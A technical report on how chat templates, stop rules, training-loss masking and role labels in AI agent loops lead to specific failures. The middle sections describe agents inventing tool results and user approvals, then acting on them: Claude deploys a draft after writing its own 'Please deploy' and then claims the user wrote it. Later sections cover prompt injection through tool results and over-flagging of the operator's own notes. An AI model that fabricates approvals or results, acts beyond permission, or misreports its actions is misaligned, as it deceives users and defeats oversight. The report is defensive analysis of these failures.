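# How message format and turn-taking rules shape the failures of AI agents

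## How an agent's conversation is built

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by exchanging messages with a person and with programs it calls. One agent might answer a shop's customers, look up their orders and issue refunds, while another reads a codebase, edits files and runs the tests. An ordinary piece of software called the harness builds the model's input, runs the programs the model calls and decides whether to run the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses "harness" in this sense for the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model and harness need a shared message format and shared rules about whose turn it is. When the format or the rules are wrong, an agent may refund an order twice, answer a question nobody asked, or stop halfway through a task without explanation.

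A language model takes a string of tokens (words, fragments of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary) and gives a probability for every possible next token. The serving software, which runs the model on the provider's machines, picks one, adds it to the string and repeats. A chat window shows separate messages, but Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that software joins them into a single prompt, which the model reads in full every time. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes instructions, questions, retrieved pages and the model's own earlier reasoning as one continuous stream. The division of that stream into messages, speakers and turns is a convention. The chat template writes it into the string, training makes the model likely to follow it, and the harness acts on it.

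### From a list of messages to one string

The harness stores the conversation as an ordered list of messages, each labelled with a role that shows whose text it is. In the common scheme, described in Open Agent Loops' *Messages & the Wire Format* for its agent software kit, the developer writes the system message, the person writes user messages, the model writes assistant messages, and the harness writes tool messages, which hold the output of programs. The role also indicates how much the model should trust the text. According to Ye and colleagues, the model should treat user messages as outside text that needs a response, and tool messages as outside text to use but never obey. Models do not reliably follow this distinction, a failure called role confusion.

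The chat template turns the list of messages into the string the model reads. It marks where each message begins and ends, and names its role, with special tokens that ordinary text should not be able to produce. Every model family has its own format. Hugging Face shows the same short chat about an order in the formats of two models. One template adds a default system message that introduces the assistant by name if the developer has supplied none. The other model's string includes a knowledge cut-off and the day's date. The model may therefore read text that no one in the conversation wrote, and a log of the messages is only an approximate record of its input. The log is even less exact with a vendor's API, because the vendor's server assembles the final string. For Codex, according to Bolin, the server also fixes the order of the system message, the tool descriptions and the developer's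 instructions.

When it is the model's turn, the template ends the string with the marker that opens an assistant message. This marker is the only signal that the model should respond, and the model continues the string from there.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a kitchen shop gives its agent two tools. `look_up_order` takes an order number and returns what the shop sold and for how much. `refund_order` takes an order number and an amount, and sends that amount back to the customer. A customer reports a cracked kettle, and by the end of the conversation the harness holds seven messages.

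| No. | Role | Written by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | developer | You handle orders for a kitchen shop. Never refund more than the customer paid. |
| 2 | user | customer | The kettle in order 7315 arrived cracked. Please refund it. |
| 3 | assistant | model | Call c1: `look_up_order`, order 7315 |
| 4 | tool | harness | Result of c1: kettle, delivered, paid $38.00 |
| 5 | assistant | model | Call c2: `refund_order`, order 7315, amount 38.00 |
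| 6 | tool | harness | Result of c2: accepted |
| 7 | assistant | model | Your $38.00 refund for the kettle is on its way. |

The harness first sends messages 1 and 2, along with descriptions of the two tools. The model responds with message 3, a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a program. The model writes only the tool's name, some arguments and a closing marker. The format page for Meta's *Llama 3.1* lists two closing markers. One ends a message and means that a tool result should follow, while the other ends the turn and means that the model has finished with the user's request. The serving software stops generation at either marker, and a vendor's API then returns a stop reason, a field giving the reason output ended. In Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude*, the stop reason for a tool call is `tool_use`. The harness then extracts the call's name, identifier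 and arguments, runs the tool, and sends back the result with the same identifier.

Meta notes that with developer-defined tools, the model ends a tool call with the "result should follow" marker only if the system prompt contains a particular line. Without that line, it uses the end-of-turn marker. A harness that treated the turn as finished would show the customer a line of code instead of running it to issue a refund.

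Now the harness appends message 4 and calls the model again. Here is roughly what the model reads at that point, with words in place of the real special tokens, the tool descriptions left out, and line breaks only to fit the page:

```
«open system» You handle orders for a kitchen shop. Never refund more
than the customer paid. «close» «open user» The kettle in order 7315
arrived cracked. Please refund it. «close» «open assistant» «call»
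look_up_order {"id": "c1", "order": 7315} «close, result expected»
«open tool» {"id": "c1", "item": "kettle", "status": "delivered",
"paid": 38.00} «close» «open assistant»
```

The model continues with the refund call, the harness runs it and appends the result, and a third call to the model produces the reply to the customer. That reply contains no tool call, so the harness stops and the customer has the floor. This cycle is the agent loop. Each call to the model, with the output it returns, is a step. A turn is everything between the customer's message and the moment control goes back to the customer, so the refund takes one turn of three steps. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to editors, draws the boundary in the same place: the turn ends once no tool calls are pending. Turns can be long. Bolin allows for hundreds of tool calls in one. (Usage in the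 research literature is loose, and a paper on "multi-turn agents" often means by a turn what is strictly a step.)

Each request carries the entire history, because the API keeps none of it. Anthropic adds that developers may write synthetic assistant messages, so the assistant label doesn't prove that the model wrote a message. Harnesses also have a strong reason to leave old messages unchanged. In Codex, Bolin explains, each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, which lets the server reuse its earlier computation. If the working directory changes mid-conversation, Codex appends a new message to report the change instead of editing the earlier one. Early messages therefore tend to stay in the history until the harness shortens it to fit the model's context window.

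### Three places for a rule

The shop's rule against over-refunding can be enforced by the model's weights, the serving software or the harness, and the choice affects how reliably it holds. If the developer only states the rule in the system prompt, compliance is a learned behaviour. Training has made the model likely to obey such instructions, but the rule holds only when the model obeys. The serving software can use constrained decoding, which blocks any next token that would break a given grammar or schema, to ensure that the amount is a number and that no required field is missing. Anthropic offers a version of this as a "strict" setting on a tool's definition. But the schema doesn't contain the kettle's price, so it can't be used to detect an excessive refund. The harness has the price because it ran the lookup, and four lines of code can compare the two amounts and reject the call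 before any money moves. That check is a structural guarantee, meaning that it holds whatever the model outputs.

Some judgments have to be left to the model. For example, harness code cannot determine whether a customer who writes "this is useless" wants a refund, a replacement or an apology.

### Pattern copying

A language model continues the patterns in its input, whether or not anyone meant them as examples. This is useful when a developer puts three sample answers in a prompt to get a fourth in the same style. In an agent's history, the model also tends to continue patterns in its own earlier steps and in the text the harness adds. This report calls that tendency pattern copying. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* documents a clear example. Some harnesses add a line of text, such as "Here's the result", after each tool result. The history then shows user text after every result,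 and Claude follows the pattern by ending its turn with an empty reply of two or three tokens. In the kettle task, the agent would stop after message 4 without issuing the refund, and the log would show an ordinary end of turn and no error.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, measured the wider tendency in eight simulated environments, including mazes, web shopping and household tasks. The small open model Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with its full history and 64.9 with only the six most recent rounds. While writing a given token, the models also paid disproportionate attention to tokens at about the same position in their own previous outputs, which is consistent with copying. The effect varied by model. GPT-4o-mini's average rose only from 64.6 to 66.0 with the shorter history, and its score fell in two of the eight environments. Cutting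 history also removes more than the patterns a model might copy, so the scores alone do not prove imitation. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) also points to imitation. It found that models' final answers were equally similar to their preceding ones whether the earlier conversation was of high or low quality, so models may copy bad steps as readily as sound ones.

### Why user text stays out of the training loss

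After a model has learned from raw text, developers fine-tune it on example conversations. The training software goes through each conversation token by token and scores the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss adds up the penalties, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. Usually only some of the tokens count:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and the mask mₜ is 1 if the assistant wrote that token and 0 otherwise. Each prediction still depends on all earlier tokens, including the user's, but the model isn't trained to predict the user's tokens. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) already used this approach, computing loss only on tokens between the assistant marker and the next user marker.

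The usual reason for not scoring the prompt is that the model's job is to answer it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that scoring the prompt wastes training signal and can lead a model to memorise prompts. The same logic applies to tool results when training agents. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) masks both user text and tool output, and scores only the model's reasoning and calls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) extends the rule to reinforcement learning, where an unmasked result would train the model to predict a search engine's output as though it were the model's own choice. Practice varies on which assistant messages to score. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model, the first scored on every assistant message and the second, which reasons before answering, only on the last. Masking may also be off by default, as it is for ordinary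 chat data in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used training library.

Fine-tuning therefore teaches a model how to write an assistant message and close it, but teaches it nothing directly about what to write next, under a user label. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested what models write there. It had each of 11 open-weight models answer a question, appended the marker that opens a user message, and had the model continue. When the most likely token was always chosen, five of the eight Qwen3.5 models never produced a real follow-up on a set of school mathematics problems. Typically, a model repeated the original question or continued as the assistant. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of those problems, so general ability was not the obstacle. However, two gpt-oss models produced real follow-ups 17–21% of the time on hard science questions,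 and more random sampling raised one Qwen model's rate on the mathematics problems from 0% to 22%.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite experiment and trained a model on the user's side of real conversations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On real users' messages their model scored 5.60, against 26.19 for an assistant model of the same size and family. The raw model they started from scored 98.29, worse than either, so assistant training is unlikely to have removed an existing skill. More likely, nobody had trained the model to write the user's turns. Neither study isolates masking as the cause, but both results are what we would expect from masking. If the model keeps generating past message 7 in the kettle task, the most likely continuation under the customer's label is a repeat of the complaint about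 order 7315. A harness that let this invented turn through would then have a second refund request that the customer never made.

### The decisions to make

Anyone who builds an agent settles the following questions, if only by accepting a library's defaults.

| Decision | Misbehaviour it governs | In the kettle task |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model's output stops | The model writes the user's messages or the tool's results itself | A made-up price, then a refund based on it |
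| How the string marks each speaker | Text from one source passes for text from another | An instruction hidden in an order note counts as the customer's wish |
| What form calls and results take | Malformed calls, calls announced but never made, results matched to the wrong call | "I'll refund that now", and no call |
| Which reasoning stays in the history | The model loses its plan between steps or repeats work | A second lookup of order 7315 |
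| Whether several calls run at once | Calls that rely on results not yet in, or that collide | A refund for a guessed amount |
| What ends the turn | Early stops, empty replies, endless loops | Silence after message 4 |
| How control passes to a person or another agent | Action without the awaited answer, or by two agents at once | A refund before the manager approves it |

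## Setting where the model's output stops

A language model has no way to pause and wait for an answer. The serving software requests one token after another until a rule in its code makes it halt. In the kettle task, that rule should fire as soon as the model has written its lookup call. If no rule fires, the string ends with a finished call, and the likeliest thing to follow a finished call is its result. So the model writes the result itself and carries on:

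```
look_up_order {"id": "c1", "order": 7315} «close, result expected»
«open tool» {"id": "c1", "item": "kettle", "status": "delivered",
"paid": 45.00} «close» «open assistant» «call» refund_order
{"id": "c2", "order": 7315, "amount": 45.00} «close, result expected»
```

The model wrote all of this in one step, and nothing queried the shop's database. The customer paid $38.00, but the model wrote $45.00 because a price belongs in that position and $45.00 is plausible for a kettle. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, whoever wrote them, so the refund call uses the invented price as it would use a real one. The model may then write "accepted", a reply to the customer, and the customer's thanks.

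The damage depends on how the harness handles this output. A harness that runs the first call and discards the rest gets the real price and wastes some tokens. A harness that runs every call in the output refunds $45.00. If it also saves the whole output in the history, the model will read a false tool result at every later step.

### ReAct's stop rule

Early agents ran this risk at every step, because their tool calls were ordinary text. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had Google's PaLM-540B answer questions by alternating three kinds of line: a thought, an action such as searching Wikipedia, and an observation containing the search results. They showed the model this format through three to six worked examples in the prompt, rather than by training it, and the examples included the observations. A model that continued the pattern would therefore write the observations too.

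A stop sequence prevented that. According to *ReAct 论文注解*, a Chinese-language annotation of the paper and its code, the program had the model continue from "Thought 1:" and stopped it at a new line beginning "Observation 1:". The program then ran the search, added the real result and called the model again from "Thought 2:". LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, adopted the design with a default stop at a new line followed by "Observation". According to its documentation, the stop is meant to prevent hallucination.

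ReAct's main advantage depended on stopping the model before it wrote its own observations. Yao and colleagues read 200 attempts, half from ReAct and half from a method that reasoned without searching. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures in the method without search and none of ReAct's. If the model had written the observations itself, they would have been invented too, under a heading that made them look like evidence.

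Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on 3,000 successful attempts, training them to produce the thoughts, actions and observations. It later became usual to mask tool results so that the model isn't trained to produce them. Without masking, the model learns to write search results itself, and only the stop rule prevents it from inventing them.

Native tool calls replaced the stop word with a special token. Developers now train models to write each call between reserved markers. The server automatically stops generation at the closing marker, and the tool's result comes back in a separate message. With Anthropic's API, the harness receives the stop reason `tool_use` and needs no stop list. LangChain warns that its ReAct function, *create_react_agent*, is old and poorly suited to production. In 2026 the function is still available in a package called "classic", and it still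 stops the model's output at "Observation" by default.

Native calls structurally guarantee only part of the arrangement. The server always halts at the closing token, but the model writes that token only because it has learned to. A model can still describe, in ordinary prose, a result it never received. In *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, the user therealjhuber recounts how Claude reported finding a malicious instruction in the output of an audit and asked what to do about it. The user chose an option, then asked whether the finding was real. Claude searched the saved output files, found no match and replied that it had invented the whole event.

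Cancelled and interrupted commands seem especially prone to this. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects user reports of Claude inventing output, and in one case a user instruction, after the harness cancelled some calls in a group. Its author sells a handbook on such failures, so the collection is more useful for finding cases to investigate than for estimating how often they occur. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) reports that when Claude Code summarised long sessions to save space, some summaries recorded partial output from timed-out commands as confirmed results, which later sessions took as true. The harness has to catch all of these errors by comparing the model's account with its own record of which programs ran and how they ended, since a stop rule can't detect them.

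### Plain strings and special tokens

The serving software looks for a stop string in the model's output without regard to meaning. LangChain's default stop string would cut off a laboratory report at the heading "Observations". Anthropic's documentation demonstrates stop sequences with the word "END", which also closes a block in SQL, so a coding agent with that setting could lose the rest of a database script. Anthropic's API returns a separate stop reason, `stop_sequence`, and the matching string, so a harness that checks both can distinguish an accidental cut from a finished answer.

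A stop string can also fail to match when it should. ReAct's numbered stop string, such as "Observation 3:", won't match if the model miscounts and writes "Observation 4:" or labels the line "Result:" instead. A more specific string causes fewer accidental cuts but more missed stops.

A special token avoids most of this trouble because it is a single entry in the model's vocabulary. The model can write about observations, or quote a play in which a character is called Human, without producing the token. The server detects it by comparing two numbers, so variations in spelling or layout can't interfere.

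The server still needs the right list of stop tokens, and with an open-weight model, whoever runs the server has to supply it. For example, a Llama 3.1 server that lists only the end-of-turn marker will pass tests of ordinary chat, since ordinary replies end with that marker. But it will keep generating past the first tool call that ends with the "result should follow" marker. The same thing can happen when a developer adds a stop string and the server replaces the default list with it.

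A missing end token usually shows up in a log as an answer that runs to the length limit. Another sign is a lone "user" or "assistant" in the middle of a reply, which suggests that the model went past the end of its message. These words appear because many templates write the role as an ordinary word next to a special token, and most display software hides the token but leaves the word. A developer can test a server by sending one request that needs a tool and one that doesn't, with special tokens visible, and checking which token ended each output.

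### Calls cut off by a length limit

The harness also sets a maximum number of output tokens per step, which can cut off a call partway through and leave JSON with no closing bracket. Some parsers add the missing bracket. That might do no harm in a refund call, but a call that writes a file could replace the whole file with only the first part of the intended text.

When a response from Anthropic's API has the stop reason `max_tokens` and ends with an unfinished tool call, Anthropic advises sending the request again with a higher output limit. The stop reason `model_context_window_exceeded` means that the conversation has filled the model's context window. A higher output limit can't help in that case, so the harness has to shorten the history before trying again.

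A short sample loop in Anthropic's documentation runs tools when the stop reason is `tool_use` and returns any other response as final. An agent that used this loop unchanged would treat a half-written tool call as the end of the job. It is safer to handle each stop reason by name, treat unfamiliar ones as errors, and run a call only when the stop reason confirms that the model finished writing it.

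A retry after the model reaches its output limit also has to change something, or it can fail the same way. In *Claude agents (Sonnet/Opus 4.6 thinking) frequently hit “maximum token output exceed” error*, a user of Google's Antigravity editor describes an agent that reached the limit, retried automatically and often hit the same error again. The harness can raise the limit or have the model write a long file in parts, and it should give up after a few attempts.

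### Claude Code and the message headed "Human:"

In 2026 several users reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written messages in their name and then followed the instructions in them. In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, Young (2026) describes a case where the agent was monitoring the training of other models in a loop. Between checks, it wrote itself a message headed "Human:" and acted on it. Some of these messages contained requests to change how it did the monitoring, and it made those changes. Young saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

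A commenter on Young's post had a similar experience in late March. After Claude asked whether to commit its changes and update the project's instructions, a notice arrived that a background agent had finished. The next text read "Yes, please commit" and went on to choose a new default for the experiments. The commenter interrupted before any harm was done.

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer (January 2026) describes asking Claude for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude listed them, then invented a reply from Dwyer: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." Dwyer had switched off permission checks, so Claude was able to publish the draft, including the errors, without approval. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In a second case, after failing to finish a search for cheap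 flights, Claude asked whether to run it again, answered its own question with "That's enough, thanks!" and added that "I" would check the missing routes by hand.

Another commenter on Young's post worried that a model could reconcile cheating with obedience by inventing permission, for instance by imagining a user who lets it skip a failing test. The flight search comes closest to this, since the invented reply excused unfinished work. But one anecdote can't establish a motive, and the model may have answered its own question simply because an answer was likely to come next in the text.

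### Who wrote the message, and who mislabelled it

In April, Dwyer (2026) argued in *Claude mixes up who said what* that the harness, Claude Code, wrongly labels text the model wrote for itself as the user's. Two other explanations put the fault in the model. It may write a role header such as "Human:" as ordinary text, which no stop rule catches because the server stops only at a special token. Or it may write something that sounds like the user, without a header, and later misread it as the user's. The raw log of requests and responses between the harness and the model would look different in each case.

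| Explanation | The response in which the text first appears | The next request to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabels the model's text | The text is in the model's answer or reasoning | The text is in a user message that nobody typed |
| The model writes a role header as ordinary text | "Human:" and the invented message are inside the assistant's output, perhaps followed by the action they call for | The text is still in an assistant message |
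| The model misreads its own text | User-like words with no header are inside the assistant's output | The text is in an assistant message, correctly labelled, and the model still attributes it to the user |

The model's two faults can occur together, when a header makes the text look like the user's and the model misreads the text and so obeys it. A server that failed to halt at a real end token would leave a different trace, a special token in the middle of the response.

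Young and Dwyer published screenshots and quotations, which can't show whether the harness or the model was at fault. Dwyer blamed the harness because Claude stated so confidently that the user had spoken, but a model that misread a correctly labelled history would sound just as confident. In July, Nicholls (2026, *What Claude Saw Below*) found a similar failure after sending Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 prompts that broke off mid-sentence. The models often responded with messages in a user's voice or with whole dialogues between "Human" and "Assistant". When Nicholls asked follow-up questions, the model firmly attributed its previous output to Nicholls. The same thing happened through the API, without Claude Code. The prompts were odd and weren't agent tasks, but the results show that a model can invent a user's message and then misattribute it without a coding harness.

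The late-March excerpt also suggests that the error came from the model. The invented "Yes, please commit" appears beside the bullet that Claude Code puts before the agent's output, while what the commenter actually typed has a different mark. So the interface, at least, had not recorded the approval as the user's.

The best evidence comes from Cursor, a code editor with its own harness. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), a user running Opus 4.7 reported that the agent had offered options and then obeyed a message choosing B that the user never sent. The message began with "Human:" and a date, and sat inside the tags that Cursor puts around real user input. Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The model was echoing those tags in its output because Cursor had not escaped them (rewritten them so they couldn't be mistaken for real markup). Separately, Cursor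 was adding a line to tell the model that its last response had been interrupted, even when the response was complete. The staff later reported progress on the false interruptions but were still tracking the fake user messages.

Claude Code has had labelling faults as well. In June 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug that treated messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic notices from other software) as keyboard input. Such a message could approve a pending action in auto mode, in which Claude Code makes many permission decisions without asking. The harness was at fault, but the mislabelled text came from other programs, so the bug doesn't explain where a fluent "Please deploy" came from.

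A notice in the user's place could still prompt the model to invent the user's reply. *F 002 claude user role is not human* (2026) analysed one user's Claude Code history and found that 86.7% of the entries labelled "user" were probably not typed by a person. They were tool results and text the harness had inserted. If Claude asks a question and a notice arrives under the user's label, the question is followed by a user turn that doesn't answer it, and the model may supply the missing answer. This would fit the late-March case, where the approval came straight after a background agent finished.

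Anthropic has come closest to a public explanation in a July 2026 release note. Claude Code's notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, which Anthropic describes as "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". In the note, Anthropic treats invented approvals as a real problem and connects them with background notices, but it doesn't give a cause.

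The model probably writes the invented messages and then misreads them. Notices placed under the user's label probably triggered some of the cases. Ye and colleagues' probes of how models represent speakers also make misreading plausible. In an update, Dwyer noted doubts about the harness theory because readers had seen similar mix-ups in other products, including ChatGPT, often in very long conversations. None of the accounts gives a rate for these failures. Those that name a model concern Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

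### Checks that catch invented messages

Anthropic's fix for background notices works only if the model notices the new sentence and draws the right conclusion from it. The June fix is stronger because code now classes those deliveries as notifications, so they can't approve anything in auto mode, however the model interprets them.

A harness can also scan each output for a line that begins with a role header or one of the harness's own tags. If it finds one, it should hold back any later call in that output and ask the person. Using "Human:" as a stop string would be cruder because it would also cut off an agent that might have good reason to write a dialogue or edit a file of chat transcripts. Escaping the harness's tags in ordinary text also helps keep them from being confused with real ones.

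Notices from the harness should have a label other than "user" if the API allows it. Newer versions of Claude Code send some messages labeled "system" in the middle of a conversation. vLLM, a popular program for serving open-weight models, rejected those requests because it accepted only "user" and "assistant" messages mid-conversation. Syraxius proposed a fix in *Normalize Claude Code system messages*.

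The most useful check is a record of each message's origin, which the harness keeps outside the transcript. Suppose the shop's agent asks whether to refund $38.00, a stock check finishes in the background, and the model writes "Yes, please go ahead." The harness's own record might read:

```
14:02:11  keyboard   customer reports cracked kettle, order 7315
14:02:14  process    look_up_order, call c1, exit code 0
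14:02:31  scheduler  stock check finished
```

The harness holds the refund because no keyboard entry follows the question. Approval depends on a real user event, not on words in the transcript. The same record exposes invented tool results, since a real result has a process entry with a matching call identifier. The exit code shows whether the command finished or was killed partway through. The faulty session summaries left out this detail.

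The agent must not be able to edit this record. Coding agents can often write to the disk where their transcripts are stored. The July release of Claude Code also added a rule to block tampering with transcript files in auto mode. Developers should save the raw requests and responses too, with special tokens visible. Anyone who finds an unexplained "Please deploy" can then check whether it was in the model's output or a user message, and tell a harness fault from a model fault.

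## Marking who said what

The harness can record exactly where each message came from, but the model doesn't receive that record. The model relies on the role label to determine where a text came from, what authority it has and how to respond to it.

Labels took on these jobs gradually. Before chat formats existed, a model given "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?", so people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts to get an answer. Developers later replaced those words with special tokens and added more roles as they needed them. Ye and colleagues argue that roles exist to separate text that training has to treat differently. The boundary between the user and tool roles separates instructions from data, and any agent that reads web pages or order notes depends on it.

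The ranking of roles by authority is called the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's order as system, developer, user, tool. At OpenAI the system message comes from the model's provider and the developer message from whoever builds the application. (In the kettle task, the system message does the developer's job.) Their definition starts with all possible responses and goes through the roles from the top. If B is the set of responses still allowed, and C is the set that would satisfy the next role's instructions, then:

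new B = B ∩ C, if at least one response is in both sets
new B = B, otherwise

The shop's rule limits refunds to $38.00. If the customer demands $60.00, no response can satisfy both the shop and the customer, so the demand has no effect. If the customer asks for a reply in French, the model should comply, because the request doesn't conflict with the rule.

Read literally, this definition also lets the model follow instructions in a tool result whenever they don't conflict with those from a higher role. Suppose a courier's note in the order record says to send the customer a $10 voucher. That conflicts with neither the shop's rule nor the customer's request, so the agent would send it. Ye and colleagues' stricter rule would prevent this, because it says the model should use tool text but never obey it. Since the ranking alone doesn't settle whether to obey such a note, it's worth following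 the advice in Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* and stating in the system prompt that retrieved content can't change the agent's goals or trigger calls the user didn't ask for.

### Why a label isn't a barrier

An operating system checks a file's permissions before a program can read it, but no similar check controls whether the words of a tool result can affect the model's next token. Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that text from every source passes through the same layers of the model. Training makes the model likely to take a label into account when interpreting the words it marks, but the words also affect the interpretation.

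Databases once had a similar problem. Programs built commands by pasting a visitor's text into a string, so a visitor could write text that the database would run as part of the command. The solution, as *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) recounts, was to send the command and the visitor's text as separate arguments. A harness can keep instructions and data separate in the same way until the chat template joins them. After that, the model can distinguish them only by using the labels and its training.

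### What the role probes found

Ye and colleagues wanted to measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text, regardless of its label. A classifier trained on ordinary conversations might learn only the style, because messages with user tags also sound like users. So for each model they took 250 passages of web text and made five versions of each, identical except for the tags around the text: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool.

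At every layer, a model computes a hidden state for each token, a long list of numbers that it uses in later processing. Ye and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict the role tags from the hidden state h of a token inside them:

P(role r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

Training sets the weights w and b for each role, and the sum over all roles s makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ye and colleagues call the probability "Userness" for the user role and "Toolness" for the tool role. They excluded the tag tokens and balanced the passages' positions in the string, so the probe could learn only how tags change the hidden states of the words they enclose.

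They then applied the probes to real conversations. In a chat about growing tomatoes, the reasoning written by the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b scored 85% as reasoning with correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole chat, reasoning included, inside user tags.

In a larger test with 200 conversations and four models, Ye and colleagues measured text that users had actually written, first inside user tags and then inside tool tags.

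| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The label had a small effect compared with how the text sounded. Userness would be close to zero in tool tags if the label alone decided it. Assistant-style text was even less affected by the label, scoring 85–98% as assistant text inside tool tags.

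Userness also predicted whether gpt-oss-20b would follow a command that the user hadn't given. Across 1,000 trials with such a command in a web page, the model followed it 2% of the time in the lowest band of Userness and 70% in the highest.

These results cover four models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the 1,000 trials used only the smallest model and ten Wikipedia pages. Larger commercial models may represent roles differently. High Userness in tool tags means that user-like style and a user tag move the hidden state in much the same direction, but the model could still hold the correct label in a form that a linear probe doesn't detect.

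Gupta and Tembey tested an adapted version of the method on two other models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They scored how much outside text resembled system text and reported AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen injected text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (guessing would give 0.5). AUROC was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for injections that the model went on to obey, and 0.63 and 0.76 for injections that failed. So role confusion seems to track whether outside text takes control, even on models Ye and colleagues hadn't studied. But a different signal, which measures how far the model's attention moves from the user's task to the outside text, did better on successful injections, at 0.95 and 0.89. Both models are moderate in size, and all the prompts used the same format.

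Ye and colleagues conclude that models obey injected text because they mistake its source, but that can't be the whole explanation. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues (2026) on 634 turns in which a probe flagged an injection in Qwen3-8B's input. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took no defensive action. Better perception of roles wouldn't fix those cases, since the model had already noticed the danger. Under either explanation, a harness designer who labels text correctly makes the right behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Models can also mistake the source of text without an attacker, as Claude probably did when it obeyed user messages it had written itself.

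### Where the operator's instructions go

The operator, the business that runs the agent, often has something to tell the model after a conversation has started. The shop might lower its refund limit at noon, or its payment system might go down. The harness can put this information in any of four places.

| Place | How the model should treat it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt at the top | As the operator's instruction for the whole conversation | Any edit makes the server process the whole history again |
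| User message | As the customer's words | System instructions outrank it, and the customer can contradict it |
| Tool result | As outside data | The model may ignore it or report it as an attack |
| System message later in the conversation | As the operator's instruction from that point on | Only some models accept it, and only in certain positions |

The last option, which is fairly new, is described in Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*. The harness adds a message with the system role at the point where the instruction starts to apply. Everything before it stays the same, so the server can reuse its earlier computation. A later system message takes priority over an earlier one, and both take priority over the customer's messages.

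The API accepts the new message only after a user message or a tool result, and only at the end of the list or right before an assistant message. If the harness puts it between a tool call and its result, the request fails with an error. Support begins with Claude Opus 4.8. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, which covers the feature on Amazon Bedrock, lists Claude Sonnet 5 as supported, while Anthropic's list includes only Sonnet 5.5 among the Sonnet models. A harness that works with several models or hosts therefore needs a fallback, usually a user message with a clear heading, which carries less authority than a system message.

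A model may not give such a message the authority of a system prompt. Ye and colleagues put a correctly tagged system prompt about 100 tokens into a string, and their measure, based on gpt-oss-20b's hidden states, scored it as only 5% system text. Untagged text at the start of the string scored close to 100%, so position mattered far more than the tag. On 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the ratio of system to user scores also predicted which instruction the model would follow, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for length alone. Anthropic documents later system messages as a feature of its newer models, so the result for gpt-oss-20b may not carry over to them. An operator can check by sending a late system instruction that conflicts with a user's request and counting how often the model follows the system instruction.

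Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even in a system message. A statement of fact, such as "The payment system is down, so refunds will fail until 15:00," is therefore more effective than an instruction like "Ignore what the customer said."

A harness that adds a reminder after every tool result soon fills the history with copies. Anthropic has a setting in beta that shows a system message to the model only until the next user message or tool result arrives. The harness still sends the old copies, so the cached computation remains valid, but the model no longer reads them. This should also reduce pattern copying, since the model sees only one reminder.

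Whatever the harness puts in a system message gains the operator's authority. If the shop's code copied a courier's note into a system message, the note would outrank the customer's messages. Anthropic warns developers never to put retrieved documents or tool output in system messages.

### When Claude distrusts its own operator

Developers sometimes put instructions in tool results because the tool is where the relevant code runs. In the kettle task, the lookup tool might return this:

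```
{"item": "kettle", "status": "delivered", "paid": 38.00,
 "note": "Before any refund, ask the customer for a photo."}
```

The shop wrote that note and wants Claude to follow it. But Claude may refuse to act on the result, or may tell the customer that the order record contains a suspicious instruction and ask whether to follow it. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* lists both symptoms under the heading "Claude flags tool results as prompt injection". This happens because Anthropic trains Claude to treat instructions in tool results as possibly written by a third party. Claude can't tell the shop's note from an intruder's, since both arrive by the same route with the same label.

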